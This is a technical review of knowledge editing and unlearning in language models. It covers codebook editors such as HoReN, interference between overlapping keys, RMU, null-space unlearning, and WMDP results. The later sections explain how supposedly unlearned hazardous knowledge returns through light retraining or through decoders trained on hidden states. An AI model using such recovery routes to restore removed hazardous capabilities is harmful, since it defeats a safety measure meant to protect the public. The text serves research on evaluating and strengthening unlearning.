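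With the added facts, ordinary fine-tuning's score rose from 19.2% to 65.5%, a gain about as large as MEMIT's. This supports the view that missing consequences are mainly a problem of inference, not storage. Relation specificity under MEMIT stayed near 40% with or without the rules, so ChainEdit did little to protect facts about the subject that should have remained the same.

The rules also have drawbacks. They turn each edit into several, and if the model is wrong about who Alice's father married, ChainEdit writes the mistake into the weights. Some rules allow more than one result. For example, if an edit makes two people siblings, either could be assigned the other's father. In these tests, Dong and colleagues undid each edit before making the next, so the scores above don't measure what happens as the extra edits accumulate.

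### Keeping new facts in a separate store

Storing edits separately leaves the model's original weights unchanged. HoReN stores them in a list of keys and values attached to a late layer, which Fang and colleagues call a codebook. The codebook design comes from GRACE, a 2023 method. For each edit, HoReN averages the layer's input vectors over the last part of the prompt (usually the final 60% of tokens), scales the result to length 1, and stores it as the key. It then trains a value vector that produces the new answer when added to the layer's output.

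When a question arrives, HoReN computes a vector q in the same way and updates it with one step of a dense associative memory. It averages the stored keys, weighting each key kᵢ in proportion to exp(20 q·kᵢ), and scales the average to length 1. It then moves q a tenth of the way towards this average and scales q back to length 1. If the cosine similarity between q and the most similar key is now above a threshold (0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B), HoReN adds that key's value to the layer's output. Otherwise it leaves the output unchanged.

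Fang and colleagues proved that repeating the standard form of this update indefinitely pulls every question towards the stored keys, even unrelated questions. HoReN therefore stops after one step.

After 50,000 successive edits with HoReN, Llama 3.1 8B still gave the new answer more than 99% of the time, and more than 91% of the time when the question was reworded. Locality had fallen from 1.00 to 0.89. In a test with 1,000 edits, GRACE scored only 0.07 on reworded questions. Scaling the vectors to length 1 raised the score to 0.33, and adding the associative-memory step raised it to 0.93.

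Part of that last gain may come from looser matching. If only one key is nearby, the step raises a cosine of 0.82 to 0.85, which makes a match easier, as a slightly lower threshold would. Fang and colleagues kept the threshold fixed in this comparison, so their results don't separate the two effects.

The edits no longer share weights, but their keys still overlap. On WikiBigEdit, where the test questions concern the same subjects and related relations as the edits, HoReN's locality was only 0.63 to 0.68. AlphaEdit did much worse, at 0.17 to 0.27. In a codebook, a neighbouring fact receives either the whole change or none of it, depending on which side of the threshold it falls, whereas in a shared matrix it receives a share of the change that depends on the overlap.

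Isolating edits also takes a lot of space. HoReN stores about 8,000 numbers for each edit, so 50,000 edits need about 400 million, roughly seven times as many as the matrix they accompany contains. A trained model needs only about 25 parameters to store a whole invented biography.

WISE, another method from the same comparison, limits the size of its store by writing all edits into a copy of one matrix. This protects the original weights, but the edits again share a fixed space. In Llama 3.1 8B, WISE's success rate fell from 0.83 after 100 edits to 0.37 after 10,000.

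*TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) returns to a Hebbian matrix but keeps a register of every pair stored in it. To delete a fact, it subtracts that pair's outer product from the matrix. In a memory of 1,024 artificial pairs grouped by topic, a deletion typically changed other outputs by 1.8% and the most similar one by 16%, without changing any answer.

Adding facts is harder. Abdulla and colleagues show that for n keys of length 1 in d dimensions, the squared overlaps of a key with all the others add up to at least n/d − 1 on average, however an encoder chooses the keys. With 4,096 keys in 1,024 dimensions, this minimum is 3. The average sum was 4 for random keys and about 17 for keys grouped by topic. Subtracting the mean of the grouped keys from each of them lowered it to about 10.

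TANSAR therefore searches a graph of connected facts for a chain that could answer the question, rejects any chain with an outdated fact, and reads only the pairs in the chosen chain instead of the whole matrix. In a synthetic test with about 3,450 pairs and questions that combined two to four facts, this gave 99.5% correct answers, compared with about 1% from reading the whole matrix at once.

Most of the remaining difficulty came from outdated facts. Without the rules that exclude them, TANSAR's accuracy fell to 75%. A dense associative memory with the same keys and values scored 76% to 78% at its better settings, and 100% after Abdulla and colleagues deleted the outdated pairs. These tests used an artificial graph rather than a language model's own knowledge, so they are weak evidence about editing a real model.

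### Do similar facts need discrete addresses?

In *Attention Is Not Retention*, Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) argue that reliable storage of similar facts requires discrete addresses. Their system uses a hash function to compute an address from the exact subject and relation, as an ordinary database might. Even very similar facts get separate entries, so changing one can't affect another.

Zahn and colleagues' claim covers facts that a system writes into shared continuous weights while it is in use. They accept that slow pretraining can store large numbers of facts, so their argument doesn't apply to the facts a language model stored during pretraining.

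Even within that scope, the claim is too strong, because the main comparison is with a plain Hebbian memory whose older contents slowly fade. With 384-entry keys that had an average cosine of about 0.7, that memory recalled only 40% of 5 facts and 20% of 10. The projection rule, which corrects for overlap, would recall even 75 such facts exactly if their keys were linearly independent. If every pair of keys had a cosine of 0.7, though, random errors in a key would cause output errors about 1.8 times as large as with perpendicular keys. Exact recall of arbitrary values would fail only beyond 384 facts.

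Zahn and colleagues also report that a dense associative memory failed almost completely on 16,309 facts from Wikipedia. The result may depend on how sharply the memory weights the best match over the others. In Abdulla and colleagues' test, this kind of memory answered 0.1% of questions correctly at a low sharpness and 100% at higher ones. Their memory and HoReN both look facts up by similarity rather than by hash address, and both keep a separate entry for each fact. Their results are therefore better evidence for separate storage than for discrete addresses.

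A hash address also helps only if the system knows the exact subject and relation. When given both, Zahn and colleagues' store answered every question correctly. For questions in ordinary language, it had to search by similarity, and the right fact ranked first only 46% of the time and in the top five 78% of the time. Separate entries prevent stored facts from damaging one another, but the system still has to tell similar questions apart.

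### Replacing the whole MLP

An editor could store all the facts again instead of patching a crowded layer. Garcia and colleagues tested this in a one-layer transformer that completed sentences about books and their authors. They trained an MLP to hold the facts, froze it, and trained the rest of the transformer around it. To edit the facts, they replaced the old MLP with a new one trained on the revised list, without adjusting anything else.

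With 10% of the facts changed, the transformer with a replaced MLP scored 0.999 on a measure that combines results on new answers, reworded prompts and unchanged facts. AlphaEdit, the best of the other methods, scored 0.550. Replacement raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 2% on the rest of the text. When Garcia and colleagues used MLPs built from a formula instead of trained ones, replacement scored above 0.98 and the best other method scored 0.847. The advantage of replacement therefore depends partly on how the old MLP stores its facts.

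Capacity theory predicts that this should work, because changing answers doesn't increase the load. But nobody has the full list of facts in a large model. A pretrained model also spreads facts over many layers, and its MLPs do other work, such as processing grammar, that a replacement would have to reproduce. An editor could record a layer's outputs on sample text and train a new MLP to match them, but, as with AlphaEdit, this would protect only what the sample covers.

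### Isolation, paraphrases and cost

Fang and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B after 1,000 ZsRE edits allow a direct comparison of four methods:

| Method | New answer | Reworded question | Locality | Time per edit | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 4.0 s | 0.03 s |
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.7 s | 0.10 s |
| WISE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.7 s | 0.03 s |
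| HoReN | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.7 s | 0.10 s |

AlphaEdit handles reworded questions well and doesn't increase the model's size or running time, but it changes many unrelated answers. NAMET and AdaEdit need similarly little compute to run, and they also noticeably damage neighbouring facts. GRACE applies an edit only when a question matches it very closely, so its edits affect almost no unrelated answers but fail on nearly all reworded questions.

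HoReN does well on both, but its store grows with every edit and each question takes about three times as long to answer. When the questions concern the edited subjects, its advantage is smaller than it appears in the table, because any threshold loose enough to accept a reworded question will also accept some questions about neighbouring facts. ChainEdit makes more of the changes that should follow from an edit, but this takes more edits, which create more chances of interference. Replacing the MLP gives the best isolation and handles paraphrases, but it requires a complete list of facts.

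A separate store is probably the safest way to correct mistakes when there are thousands of edits. It is a poor way to remove knowledge, because the old fact remains in the frozen weights and returns when someone runs the model without the store.

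## Damage to retained knowledge in unlearning

A Hebbian memory stores each key-value pair as a separate term, so anyone who knows the key and value can subtract that pair exactly. A trained network has no separate term for each fact. Training fits the weights to all the examples together, so the weights also contain corrections for the overlaps between examples.

Under the projection rule, the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) each return only their own value. Subtracting v₁(1, 0) from the matrix deletes the first value, but the second key then returns v₂ − 0.6v₁ instead of v₂. If both answers were Paris, the score for Paris under the second key would fall from 1 to 0.4. A memory that had never stored the first pair would return v₂ for the second key and 0.6v₂ for the first.

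The standard for unlearning is usually the model that training would have produced without the forget set. Retraining a large model for every request takes far too much compute, so most methods continue training the existing model with a different objective.

### Gradient ascent and RMU

Training normally moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent moves them in the direction that raises it on the forget set, usually with a second term that keeps the loss on the retain set low. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, write the general form as

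minimize −L(forget) + α L(retain)

where α sets how strongly the method protects the retain set.

Linear regression shows how the first term damages retained knowledge. The model predicts x·θ for an input x, and its loss for a forget example with target y is ½(x·θ − y)². The gradient of this loss is (x·θ − y)x, so every ascent step moves θ along x. The prediction for a retained example z then changes (z·x)/(x·x) times as much as the prediction for x. This is the same crosstalk as in a Hebbian memory, without the whitening that ROME applies.

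Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, proved that expected squared error on the retained example is higher after unlearning than in a retrained model. The difference is proportional to (z·x)², apart from a remainder that shrinks as the dataset grows. They found the same pattern in a classifier of handwritten digits, where removing the digit 9 reduced accuracy most for the digits closest to 9 in the network's representation.

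Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. In the regression example, each step multiplies the error on the forget example by a constant factor. If the factor is 1.1, the error is about 100 times as large after 48 steps. In language models, Liu and colleagues saw the loss on the forget set rise above a retrained model's loss on the same set. Updates for one batch of forget examples also raised the loss on examples that the method had not yet used.

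The retain term repairs only part of this damage. Dolgova and Stich analysed a related method that trains on random labels for the forget set and true labels for the retain set. In their idealized setting, it can restore a retrained model's predictions for every retained training example. Predictions can still be wrong for new inputs that have a component along the forget examples. A real retain set is a small sample of what a language model knows, so most of the knowledge at risk is outside it and can be damaged in the same way.

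RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a method from 2024, changes internal vectors instead of answers. Let h(x) be the updated model's vector at a chosen layer, h₀(x) the original model's vector there, and u a random direction of length 1. The loss is

mean over the forget set of ‖h(x) − cu‖² + α · mean over the retain set of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

The first term in RMU's loss pushes the vectors for the forget set towards one fixed, meaningless point, so unlike gradient ascent it doesn't push without limit. The second term holds the vectors for the retain set where they were. RMU typically changes only the MLP weights of the chosen layer and the two before it. It still has to move the vectors for some inputs without moving those for similar inputs, which is the same problem that overlapping keys cause in editing.

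### Six models with graded entanglement

If overlap causes the damage, unlearning should do less harm in a model that represents the unwanted subject separately. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by varying the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an adjacent set, and the rest were the retain set.

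To separate biology from other subjects, they used selective gradient masking, a training method that can also remove knowledge. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Training on biology articles changed only the reserved weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so the model had to learn to do without them. Training on the remaining articles changed all the weights as usual. They trained the first model without masking and the others with masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps.

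Wybitul and colleagues kept the reserved part in place afterwards because they wanted only the separation. To measure it, they averaged each article's final-layer vectors and compared the averages across subjects. On three standard measures, biology moved further from the other subjects as the share of masked training grew. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fall roughly into two groups.

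Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model. The first, weighted gradient ascent, adds a retain term to gradient ascent and concentrates on words that the model predicts confidently. The second, weight divergence regularization, trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. The third was RMU. None of the methods used the adjacent articles or any information about the reserved weights. The researchers compared the models at equal forgetting, when each model's loss on unseen biology text had risen by 0.4, which multiplies the perplexity by about 1.5.

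| Method | Retain-set damage without masking, relative to the most separated models | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| Weight divergence | about 1.3 times | same order, small differences |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear order |

Weighted gradient ascent gave the clearest result, with the models again in two groups. For weight divergence, the differences between models were within the standard errors. RMU did very little damage to any model, and the one with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones. RMU's effect on adjacent subjects may have been too small to rank the models.

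The articles and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so neither can explain the differences. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between similarity and damage. But Wybitul and colleagues accept that masking may have changed more than entanglement. The most obvious candidate is location, since masking also gathers biology into a few weights, which might be easier to change without affecting others. Each level of masking also had only one trained model, because the five repetitions varied only the unlearning, not the original training.

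The experiment compares averages over whole articles in the last layer, but the crosstalk in the interference formula depends on the overlap between individual keys in the layers that the method changes. The results therefore support the general idea that shared structure makes unlearning more harmful, but they don't show that key overlap accounts for the factor of four.

### Predicting damage before unlearning

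Ordinary models aren't trained with masks, so someone planning to remove knowledge from one would want to know in advance what else is at risk. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, from ten subject areas, and unlearned each set separately. After gradient ascent without a retain term in Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity averaged 5.2 times its original level on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages from the same area and 2.4 times on the other areas. Two gentler methods also raised perplexity most on the forget set and least on the other areas, but the increase on the forget set was at most 65%.

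These figures overstate the loss of knowledge. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages fell by 9.3 percentage points for the forget set, 3.6 for passages from the same area and 2.9 for the others. The right answer often remains the most probable one even after a large shift in probabilities, as the margin argument predicts.

Su and colleagues then trained three simple regression models to predict the ratio of damage to forgetting. For gradient ascent in Llama, the models explained 75% to 82% of the variation in this ratio when tested on subject areas left out of the training, and 57% to 71% in a final test on another area. The most useful inputs were comparisons between the two sets of passages, such as the distance between their average text embeddings. These inputs come largely from the texts themselves, so the prediction is practical. However, it provides little evidence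 about the mechanism, because similar passages probably have similar keys but also share vocabulary and style.

*Confess What You Know* (2026) uses the model's gradients instead. For a small ascent step of size η, the loss on the retain set rises by approximately

η g(forget) · g(retain)

where each g is the gradient of the loss on that set. This is the same dot product that GradSim uses to compare facts. When a forget set included material that the model had never learned, that material caused most of the damage. Its gradient overlapped strongly with the retain set's, while the gradient for facts the model did know overlapped little. A request that is too broad can therefore do harm without removing anything.

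*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that retained examples closer to the forget set in the model's internal space lost more after unlearning. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, came closer to testing overlap. They whitened the model's internal vectors for thousands of entities and looked for pairs with a cosine of at least 0.9 in some layer. They made the model unlearn one group of entities and tested it on others that overlapped with that group. The score for these other entities, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.331, compared with 0.052 when the model unlearned a random group of the same size.

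The gap is large, and unrelated entities lost only 0.082 in the first case. But Li and colleagues matched the groups by size, not by how thoroughly the model forgot them, so stronger forgetting could explain part of the difference. Overlapping entities may also be related in meaning.

Entanglement might also predict which of the targeted facts survive. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this in four models with questions about Harry Potter and US senators. They used a network of people and things that appear together in texts, and scored how connected each question was by which of these it named and how close they were to the network's central figures. Before unlearning, models answered the more connected questions correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlations stayed positive, at 0.16 to 0.33, after a method that trains the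 model to give generic answers. They were negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, after gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs.

Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to shared weights. A well-connected fact depends on weights that many other targeted facts also use, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. Crosstalk within a forget set would have this effect. They also rewrote questions to name more or fewer entities and take the results as evidence of a causal effect. This is less convincing, because naming more entities also gives the model more hints. The figures also don't fit together well. Before the rewriting, gradient-ascent models recalled 37% of the highly connected questions and 13% of the weakly connected ones, whereas the negative correlation would imply the reverse.

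The best model for predicting correct answers reached an AUC of 0.834, meaning it ranked a correctly answered question above an incorrectly answered one about 83% of the time. But a third of the answers came from language models before unlearning, and the predictor's inputs identified those answers. Part of its performance must therefore come from language models answering better before unlearning than after.

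### A bound from image generators

The evidence above does not show that damage is unavoidable. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower limit on the damage for diffusion models, which generate images from text prompts. The paper considers how removing horses from such a model affects the donkeys it generates.

Each prompt produces an activation vector at a chosen layer. The region of a concept consists of the vectors for all prompts whose images show it, widened by a small radius. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of the target's region, by volume, that lies inside the regions of other concepts. Let ε be the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target after unlearning, and γ the average distance by which unlearning moves the activations for prompts about other concepts. Then

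γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Perfect erasure means ε = 0 and perfect preservation means γ = 0. If κ is above zero, the two exclude each other.

The first assumption is that the probability of showing a concept changes by at most a constant L times the distance an activation moves. If a prompt always produced a horse, erasure must lower that probability from 1 to ε or less, so the prompt's activation has to move by at least (1 − ε)/L. The second assumption is that erasure moves every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance. A share κ of that region also belongs to other concepts, so their activations there move too.

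The proof depends heavily on the second assumption, which requires a donkey prompt that lands in the horse region to move even if it never produced a horse. A method that could tell donkey prompts from horse prompts using other information in the network wouldn't have to move it. The proof also needs a regularity condition, because κ is a share of the target's region while γ is an average over prompts about other things. If few of those prompts fall in the shared part, κ could be large and the average damage small.

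Volume is also a poor measure of overlap in high dimensions. Two balls of radius 1 whose centres are only 0.5 apart share less than a trillionth of their volume in 1,000 dimensions. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate κ by counting how many of the target's sampled activations lie close to an activation from a neighbouring concept. This is sensible, but their experiments then test whether nearby activations predict damage, rather than testing the theorem exactly as stated.

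None of 13 methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with five targets, both erased the target in more than 90% of direct prompts and preserved more than 80% of its neighbours, on average. STEREO, one of the most aggressive, erased the target in 99.8% of prompts but preserved only 18.0% of its neighbours, while UCE erased 80.6% and preserved 88.6%. STEREO moved the neighbours' activations 3.4 times as far when it removed dogs as when it removed castles. This is close to the ratio of 3.3 between the estimated κ coefficients, which were 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles.

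Four of those five targets are animals with similar coefficients, so that comparison depends heavily on the fifth, castles. With five other targets and four methods, average preservation fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as the estimated κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The trade-off looks real, but κ explains less of it than the first comparison suggests.

The bound doesn't transfer directly to language models, which Wang and colleagues didn't test. A language model computes its answer from many positions in the text. The Eiffel Tower's city and height share one key at the end of its name, so they would be completely entangled there, but later layers use the rest of the question to distinguish them. Choosing a very large L would preserve the first assumption, but the bound would then require almost no movement. Even when the bound does require movement, an answer may stay the same if its margin is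 large.

Unlearning in a single linear layer has the same exact limit as editing. If a fact's key is a weighted sum of retained keys, no change to the layer can remove the fact without altering a retained output. This limit applies only within that layer, so changing another layer might remove the fact without this damage.

### Unlearning in the null space

Null-space unlearning is meant to stay within this limit by confining changes to directions that retained knowledge hardly uses, an idea borrowed from AlphaEdit. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, UUE, which inserts a new matrix after the MLP in several middle layers. The matrix starts as the identity I, so it has no effect until UUE adds a change E to it.

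Let the columns of H(R) and H(F) be the MLP outputs for the retain and forget sets. As in AlphaEdit, a projection N keeps only the directions in which H(R)H(R)ᵀ has eigenvalues below a threshold τ. UUE then solves

minimize ‖(I + E)H(F) + A‖² + λ‖E‖²  subject to E = EN

The columns of A are versions of the forget vectors that make the original answers more likely, so the first term pushes the outputs towards their opposites. The constraint limits ‖EH(R)‖ to at most √τ‖E‖ and implies that EH(F) = ENH(F). If the forget vectors have no component in the allowed directions, NH(F) is zero and no permitted change can affect their outputs.

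How much room is left depends on the subject. On TOFU, a test with 200 invented authors, UUE removed 1% of the authors from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The similarity of the model's answers to the original ones fell from 0.95 to 0.32 for the removed authors, but only from 0.929 to 0.923 for the rest. A model retrained without the removed authors scored 0.44 on them, so UUE went somewhat further than necessary. Raising τ from 0.01 to 0.1 caused almost no further forgetting and slightly more damage.

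Hazardous knowledge was harder to isolate. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that could help someone cause harm, and guessing gives 25%. These are the results for Zephyr-7B, with general knowledge measured by MMLU questions on related topics:

| Method | WMDP biology and cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.5% | 24.3% |
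| RMU | 35.6% | 42.4% |
| UUE | 35.4% | 48.7% |

Gradient ascent reduced both scores to the level of guessing, so it didn't remove hazardous knowledge selectively. UUE removed about as much hazardous knowledge as RMU and scored six points higher on MMLU, which suggests that the projection helps, but it still lost 12 points. One reason may be that the projection protects only what the retain sample covers, which in these tests was general Wikipedia text.

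Protecting more retained knowledge would leave fewer directions for unlearning. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a critical open question whether enough directions remain after protecting harmless material from the same field. *KUDA* (2026) also relaxes the null space with a threshold, but applies the projection to the gradients during training. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) describes two other methods. One keeps its updates at right angles to the gradients of retained examples, and the other works mainly in directions taken from the forget set and protects the rest only indirectly.

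### Was the change localized?

A method can lower the right test scores and still disturb much of the model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look for this by measuring how sensitive the loss is to each weight before and after unlearning. For a given body of text, the sensitivity Fᵢ of weight i is the average of its squared gradient. The shift caused by unlearning is

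‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖

where F lists the sensitivities in the original model and F′ those in the unlearned one. TRIAGE calculates the shift for the forget set, for adjacent material that should stay, and for general text. It then sorts the result into one of four classes. The table gives the rules in the order in which TRIAGE applies them, with results for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP:

| Class | Rule | Methods | Example: shift on forget, adjacent and general text |
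|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | All three shifts below 1.5% | ATU, Obliviate, RSV | ATU: 0.03%, 0.03%, 0.2% |
| Globally destructive | General shift above 1% and at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two | Gradient ascent with and without a retain term, LoKU+FILA, SPUL | Gradient ascent: 4.2%, 6.9%, 15.3% |
| Partially localized | Forget shift larger than adjacent shift | RMU | RMU: 7.1%, 6.0%, 0.2% |
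| Collateral dominant | Adjacent shift at least as large as forget shift | Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | DPO: 7.6%, 17.8%, 0.2% |

RMU was the only one of the 12 methods that changed the forget set more than adjacent material, and even this is uncertain because the confidence intervals for the two changes overlap. A method's class also depended on the model and the task. RMU was classed as a no-op in Qwen3-32B but as collateral dominant in Zephyr-7B, and NPO was classed as collateral dominant on WMDP but as partially localized when the task was to forget a series of books.

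A shift in sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou measured each method's selectivity by sensitivity shifts and by test scores, and found almost no correlation between the two (−0.13). DPO had the largest average shift on adjacent material but lowered accuracy there by only 6.6%, relative to the original score. RMU, the most localized method, lowered accuracy by 48% on the hazardous questions and by 28% on neighbouring questions about virology, college biology and computer security.

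## Why unlearned knowledge can return, and whether capacity is the cause

RMU's effect on Llama 3.1 8B was easy to undo. When Ataee and Triantafillou trained the unlearned model a modest amount further, its accuracy on the hazardous questions rose by 27 percentage points, roughly as much as RMU had lowered it. After Adaptive-RMU, a variant of the method, the same training restored 30 points.

When a model gives unlearned answers again after further training, either the training retaught them or they had never left the weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels of unlearning. With behavioural suppression, the model stops giving the answers in ordinary use. With representation-level attenuation, its internal vectors carry less of the information, but someone may still recover part of it. With full removal, none of the information remains in the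 outputs or the internal vectors. The survey classifies most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression.

### What a low WMDP score shows

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is a public test of hazardous knowledge, designed not to be hazardous itself. Its questions cover material that leads up to dangerous knowledge, borders on it or forms one component of it, and experts removed anything they considered sensitive. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the final version has 3,668.

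Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive, to check that the public questions are a fair stand-in for them. Both models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning.

The first version used CUT, a forerunner of RMU, for unlearning. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3% in biosecurity and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but one with a high score may still be unable to use its knowledge.

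A low test score is weaker evidence of what a model knows than a high one. The test takes the letter the model scores highest among A, B, C and D as its answer. A model that always answers A gets about 25%, whatever it knows. Even without such a bias, a model fails a question if the right letter scores slightly below any of the other three. An unlearning method therefore only has to put the right letter slightly behind, and a small later change can put it ahead again.

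Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's internal vectors. They trained the probes on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than guessing. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that CUT does more than mask the answers. But a probe can detect only what the vectors contain when the model reads the question. CUT and RMU are designed to disturb those vectors, so a probe could find little in them even if the weights still held the facts.

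### Bringing back facts by training on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition. Let Y be the right answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning removes the answer completely if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, the weights after complete unlearning should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. The definition makes sense only for answers that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

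Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so researchers test for information that remains. They unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them (628 in their experiments) and then ask about the remaining fifth (157). The facts have to be independent, such as the years of unrelated historical events, so that learning some doesn't help with the others. If the model then correctly answers questions about the facts left out of retraining, it must have kept them.

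They applied three unlearning methods (gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers), mainly to Llama 3 8B, and kept the loss of accuracy on retained questions to 5% or less. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining was at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. This ratio somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing contributes to both figures. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 52.8%, the ratio would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained only 79% of the original's lead over guessing, which would still be most of the knowledge.

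In an experiment that bears directly on capacity, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained questions dropped to 25%, and retraining still restored high accuracy on the forgotten years. The facts also often survived unlearning without the retain term, which limits damage to other knowledge.

The result was different for invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning shortly before. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the model regained less than 35% of its accuracy on birthdays, which is not far above guessing. After RMU, it regained most of its accuracy.

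Deeb and Roger checked whether the test could detect facts that are hidden one by one. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, using other people's birthdays as the retain set. Because unlearning left the first half unchanged, the information was still there. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, against 82% for the others, but retraining on part of the forget set quickly brought it back to 83%. The test can still miss knowledge if each fact is hidden in a different place, so a failure to recover facts does not prove that they were removed.

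### What the hidden states retain

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can carry an answer internally without it affecting the output. The last step of a language model multiplies an internal vector R by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. If moving R along some direction v adds the same number to every score, the probabilities don't change, so the position of R along v could record the answer.

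Let S be the sensitive content, Z the next token and C the text so far. Let μ be the average position along v for each value of S, and τ² the variance of the noise around it. The number ε measures how unequally v shifts the scores. Under further assumptions about the noise,

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ)  and  I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

where N(μ) is the entropy power, a measure of how widely μ is spread. If ε is zero, the output reveals nothing about S, however much R contains. The theorem establishes that such a model can exist, but not that unlearning produces one.

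To test real models, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate output matrix for each layer to generate written answers from that layer's vectors, rather than pick one of four letters. They trained on 80% of the forget questions and tested on the other 20%, using three benchmarks and several unlearning methods. In nearly all cases, the internal vectors yielded more of the forgotten content than the model's own output did. The results for RMU contrasted sharply with those from the earlier probes. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice score on WMDP's biology questions, 31.2% against 41.6% and 42.5% for two competitors, but it leaked more than they did when the new matrix generated free-form answers.

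This is good evidence that linear probes miss something, but it is less strict than Deeb and Roger's test. In TOFU, for example, the forget set has 400 questions about 20 invented authors. If questions about the same author appear in both the training and test sets, the trained matrix may learn facts about that author that help it answer the test questions. Running the same procedure on a model never trained on data about these authors would show how much the matrix learns from the training questions alone.

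Reisizadeh and colleagues also built a method, PARS, that trains the model to defeat such matrices. On news articles, a standard score for word-for-word recall rose from near zero to 26.8 after some retraining with PARS, and from near zero to 41.3 with a method designed to resist retraining. On TOFU, PARS and an ordinary method both scored 20.4 after retraining. Reducing what the internal vectors reveal seems to help, but it doesn't prevent the knowledge from returning.

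### Recovery, repair and collapse

A model may regain little knowledge from retraining even if unlearning worked poorly. In Ataee and Triantafillou's tests, gradient ascent and two related methods ruined the model's general abilities, so retraining restored at most 1.2 points on the hazardous questions. Models that unlearning had barely changed also regained almost nothing, because they had lost almost nothing. Anyone who reports low recovery as a success therefore has to show that the model still works.

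Some of the recovery may also come from repairing damage done by unlearning. RMU raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of about 10,000 on the hazardous texts and about 100 on neighbouring harmless texts. A model in this state can hardly process a question on the subject, and a little training may restore that ability. If the model then correctly states a fact that nobody could guess, its weights must have kept that fact. But a correct answer to a question that takes reasoning may show only that the model can reason about the subject again.

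Relearning can account for part of the return, and researchers can measure how much with a control. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) trained several unlearned models on 40 of TOFU's 400 forgotten questions, and gave the same training to a control model that had never seen any of the 400. The average probability of the right answer rose by 0.05 in the control, 0.15 in the model unlearned with their own method, 0.47 with NPO and 0.67 with RMU. At least for NPO and RMU, learning the content of the 40 examples therefore accounts for only a small part of the rise.

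### Is the store too full to change cleanly?

If facts overlap heavily, removing one damages others, so training may hide the fact instead. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) demonstrates this in a network small enough to trace completely, which compresses 16 features into four dimensions and then reconstructs them. In one version, features A and B point in exactly opposite directions, so deleting B's direction also deleted A's and raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. Training the network to output nothing for B left the error on A unchanged.

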